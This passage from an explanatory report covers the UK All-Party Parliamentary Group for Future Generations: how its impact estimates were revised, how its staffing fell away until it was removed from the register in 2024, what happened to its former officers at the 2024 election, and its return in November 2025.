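"Attribution" is the group's share of all the meaningful work that outside organisations did to bring about a change, so the shares of everyone involved add up to 100%. "Counterfactual" is the probability that the change would not have happened without the group. The counterfactual figures for different organisations can add up to far more than 100%. Hilton explained that if ten organisations each took one of ten necessary steps, each could claim a counterfactual impact of 100%.

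This is why the attribution figures could fall while the counterfactual ones stayed the same. Hilton lowered the Scottish share from 95% to 45% because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021, and their work now counted towards the total. This does not mean that Whitford and the staff had done less in 2020 than Hilton first thought. The fall from 85% to 50% is harder to interpret because the later figure covers two outcomes and the earlier one covers only the review. Hilton said the figure fell because others, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had worked to get the government to adopt the recommendations.

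All the figures are one insider's rough estimates, as the 67% illustrates. Before writing the paper on risk, the staff would have put the chance of the government acting anyway at under 10%. They raised it to about a third because success had come so easily that ministers might already have been planning a review.

The percentages also don't separate the officers' contributions from the staff's. For Scotland, Brian and Hilton gave particular credit to Whitford. The 50% covers both a committee that Rees argued for in person and a review that owed more to the staff's paper. Charalambous and a Conservative MP, Graham Stuart, wrote forewords for that paper.

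## Removal from the register in 2024 and return with new officers in 2025

By late 2022 Baylon was the group's whole secretariat. A junior colleague had resigned that March, and Hilton had cut back to about half a day a week. The table adds up the working hours that Hilton, writing as weeatquince, reported in the retrospective of 17 December 2025.

| Period | Secretariat | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
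| March 2019 to January 2021 | Hilton and Baylon, with a junior colleague from April 2020 | 1.0, then 2.0 |
| February 2021 to March 2022 | The same three people | 1.4 |
| April to October 2022 | Baylon and Hilton | 0.3 |
| About November 2022 to January 2024 | Baylon | 1.0 |
| January 2024 to October 2025 | Nobody | 0 |

The group held its last-minute annual general meeting in June 2022, when its secretariat was down to less than a third of one post.

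In early 2024 Baylon had a family emergency and flew to the United States to look after her relatives. The group's income wasn't steady enough to pay someone to cover for her, and in March it came off the register. Sam Hilton said that "without a secretariat the APPG ceased to exist."

That was true in practice, but the rules had never required a secretariat. The group claimed more than 100 members and had about a dozen officers, but it did not survive losing one member of staff. Charalambous, chair in March 2023, was probably still in the post then. Hilton was writing from the staff's perspective, and an officer might give a different account.

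Hilton does not explain which requirement the group failed to meet. It was probably not the annual meeting, because the group had until June 2024 to hold the next one unless it had changed its dates.

### The new rules

The House of Commons approved new rules for APPGs in July 2023, and existing groups had until 31 March 2024 to comply with all of them. Groups had previously needed at least four officers, but could now have no more than four, at least two of whom had to be MPs. An MP could be an officer of no more than six groups. Each group also needed at least 20 members.

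The group should have had no difficulty meeting the membership rule, but the limit on officers would have required most of them to give up their posts.

Hilton blames the group's removal on a lack of staff and money and does not mention the reform. The removal came in the same month as the reform, but the dates alone are not evidence that the reform played a part. Groups come off the register for many reasons. mySociety, a charity that builds tools for following Parliament, counted 21 removals between the editions of 1 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, long after the new rules had taken effect.

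The chair's role changed much less than the number of officers. The All-Party Parliamentary Health Group's *Registering the Result of an AGM* (2026) uses Parliament's current form to report an election held on 10 February 2026. The form's only mandatory post is still "Chair & Registered Contact", and the holder must still be an MP.

Peers can still be co-chairs, so the arrangement between Charalambous and Bird would be possible today. A co-chair still does not automatically take over when the chair leaves. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes*, which compares successive editions of the register, includes an example from the gardening and horticulture group. Valerie Vaz, the MP who chaired the group, disappeared from its entry between 12 January and 23 February 2026. Baroness Fookes, the co-chair, moved to the top of the list of officers but kept the title of co-chair, and no registered contact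 was listed.

### The 2024 election and the former officers

The group's removal from the register in March 2024 shortened its registration by only two or three months, because Parliament dissolved on 30 May for the general election of 4 July and every APPG had to register again afterwards. The group then remained unregistered for about sixteen months after the election because nobody had set it up again.

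Other groups returned to the register much sooner. mySociety counted 138 additions between 9 October and 20 November 2024. The APPG on Immigration Detention was back by December, with a Labour chair, three other officers and a long list of members.

Of the eight MPs who were named as officers in the Wikipedia lists or the staff's reports and were still alive at the election, only five kept their seats.

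| Former officer | Election of July 2024 | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bambos Charalambous (Labour) | Re-elected | Chair of the Cyprus group from October 2024; officer of the Kurds group by June 2026 |
| Daniel Zeichner (Labour) | Re-elected | Minister for food security and rural affairs, July 2024 to September 2025; chair of the data and emerging technologies group from April 2026 |
| Anna McMorrin (Labour) | Re-elected | Minister in the Wales Office from September 2025 |
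| Liz Saville Roberts (Plaid Cymru) | Re-elected | |
| Wera Hobhouse (Liberal Democrat) | Re-elected | |
| Caroline Lucas (Green) | Stood down | |
| Philippa Whitford (SNP) | Stood down | |
| Simon Fell (Conservative) | Lost his seat | |

Bird and Rees, as peers, had no seats to defend.

Charalambous remained active in all-party groups. Cyprus Mail's *Greek Cypriot MP the new chair of UK parliament's Cyprus committee* (2024) reports that the Cyprus group elected him chair at its first general meeting of the new Parliament, and that he promised to continue its efforts to restart negotiations over the divided island. For at least a year, he chaired that group while the APPG for Future Generations did not exist. mySociety also shows him joining the officers of the Kurds group, which held its annual meeting on 23 June 2026. These posts do not prove that he had lost interest in future generations,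 since the new limit would still have left him room for other groups.

Zeichner took longer to return to APPG work. As a minister, he could not run a backbench campaign on short-term thinking in government. Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026) lists him as chair and registered contact of a group that first registered on 13 April 2026, seven months after he left the government. The group has four officers, the most the rules allow.

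The gap on the Conservative side was harder to fill. The old requirement for party balance appears to have survived the reform. After the election it still meant at least one Labour and one Conservative officer, although Labour was now in government and the Conservatives in opposition. Without Gillan and Fell, Lord Balfe was the only Conservative left among the known former officers, so the group had to bring him back or find a new Conservative. His name comes from the less reliable of the two Wikipedia lists. He was willing to take on such posts, and by February 2026 he was an officer of at least four other groups, including those on Bangladesh and fair elections.

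### The return in November 2025

In Hilton's words, Baylon began "picking up the pieces" in mid-2025. The group registered again in November and started holding events the same month. In December it held a joint event with the Inter-factional Union on Strategic Foresight, a cross-party group in the Ukrainian parliament that Hilton counts among the results of the APPG's earlier work.

The group also had to rebuild its membership, because the old list belonged to the previous Parliament and 335 of the 650 MPs elected in 2024 were new to the Commons. Hilton understood that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, had redirected donations meant for the secretariat to its own Risks and Resilience Fund, partly because the APPG had not existed for a while.

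Hilton wrote that the group was back "with new officers and not expecting future challenges". That expectation is optimistic, because Hilton had by then left the project completely, and Baylon, the only person named in the retrospective as supporting the revived group, was still looking for funders. Unless the group has found other staff, another emergency could leave it in the same position as in 2024. The new officers would reduce that risk if they were willing to do the paperwork themselves, but there is no evidence yet of how they divide the work.

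### What is known about the new officers

Neither Hilton nor the undated home page of the APPG for Future Generations names the new officers. The sources document the group's return but not who chairs it now. The old lists can't be used to identify the current chair because they predate both the election and the limit of four officers.

"New officers" could mean four newcomers or a mix of newcomers and former officers. Charalambous was eligible for any post, and Bird and Rees for any except chair. There is no evidence either way on whether any of the three has held office in the group since November 2025.

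A group that registered in November should be among the 26 that mySociety counted as new between the register's editions of 9 September and 1 December 2025. The December edition should therefore list the names, parties and posts of the officers the group elected. If the paperwork reached Parliament late, they would appear in the edition of 12 January 2026 instead.

Those officers may well still be in place. According to its register entry, the Beyond Pills group met on 19 November 2024 and had until 19 March 2026 to report its next annual meeting. On the same timetable, if the Future Generations group held its first meeting in November 2025, it does not have to report another election until March 2027.

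However, officers can leave between elections. mySociety's comparison of the 18 May and 29 June 2026 editions of the register shows that at least five groups lost their chair without a replacement, including those on cricket, India and fair banking. It shows no change to an entry for Future Generations, and neither do the comparisons covering 1 December 2025 to 23 February 2026. This is only weak evidence that the same officers stayed on, because a group with no entry at all would also show no change. The comparisons also don't cover changes between 23 February and 18 May or after 29 June.
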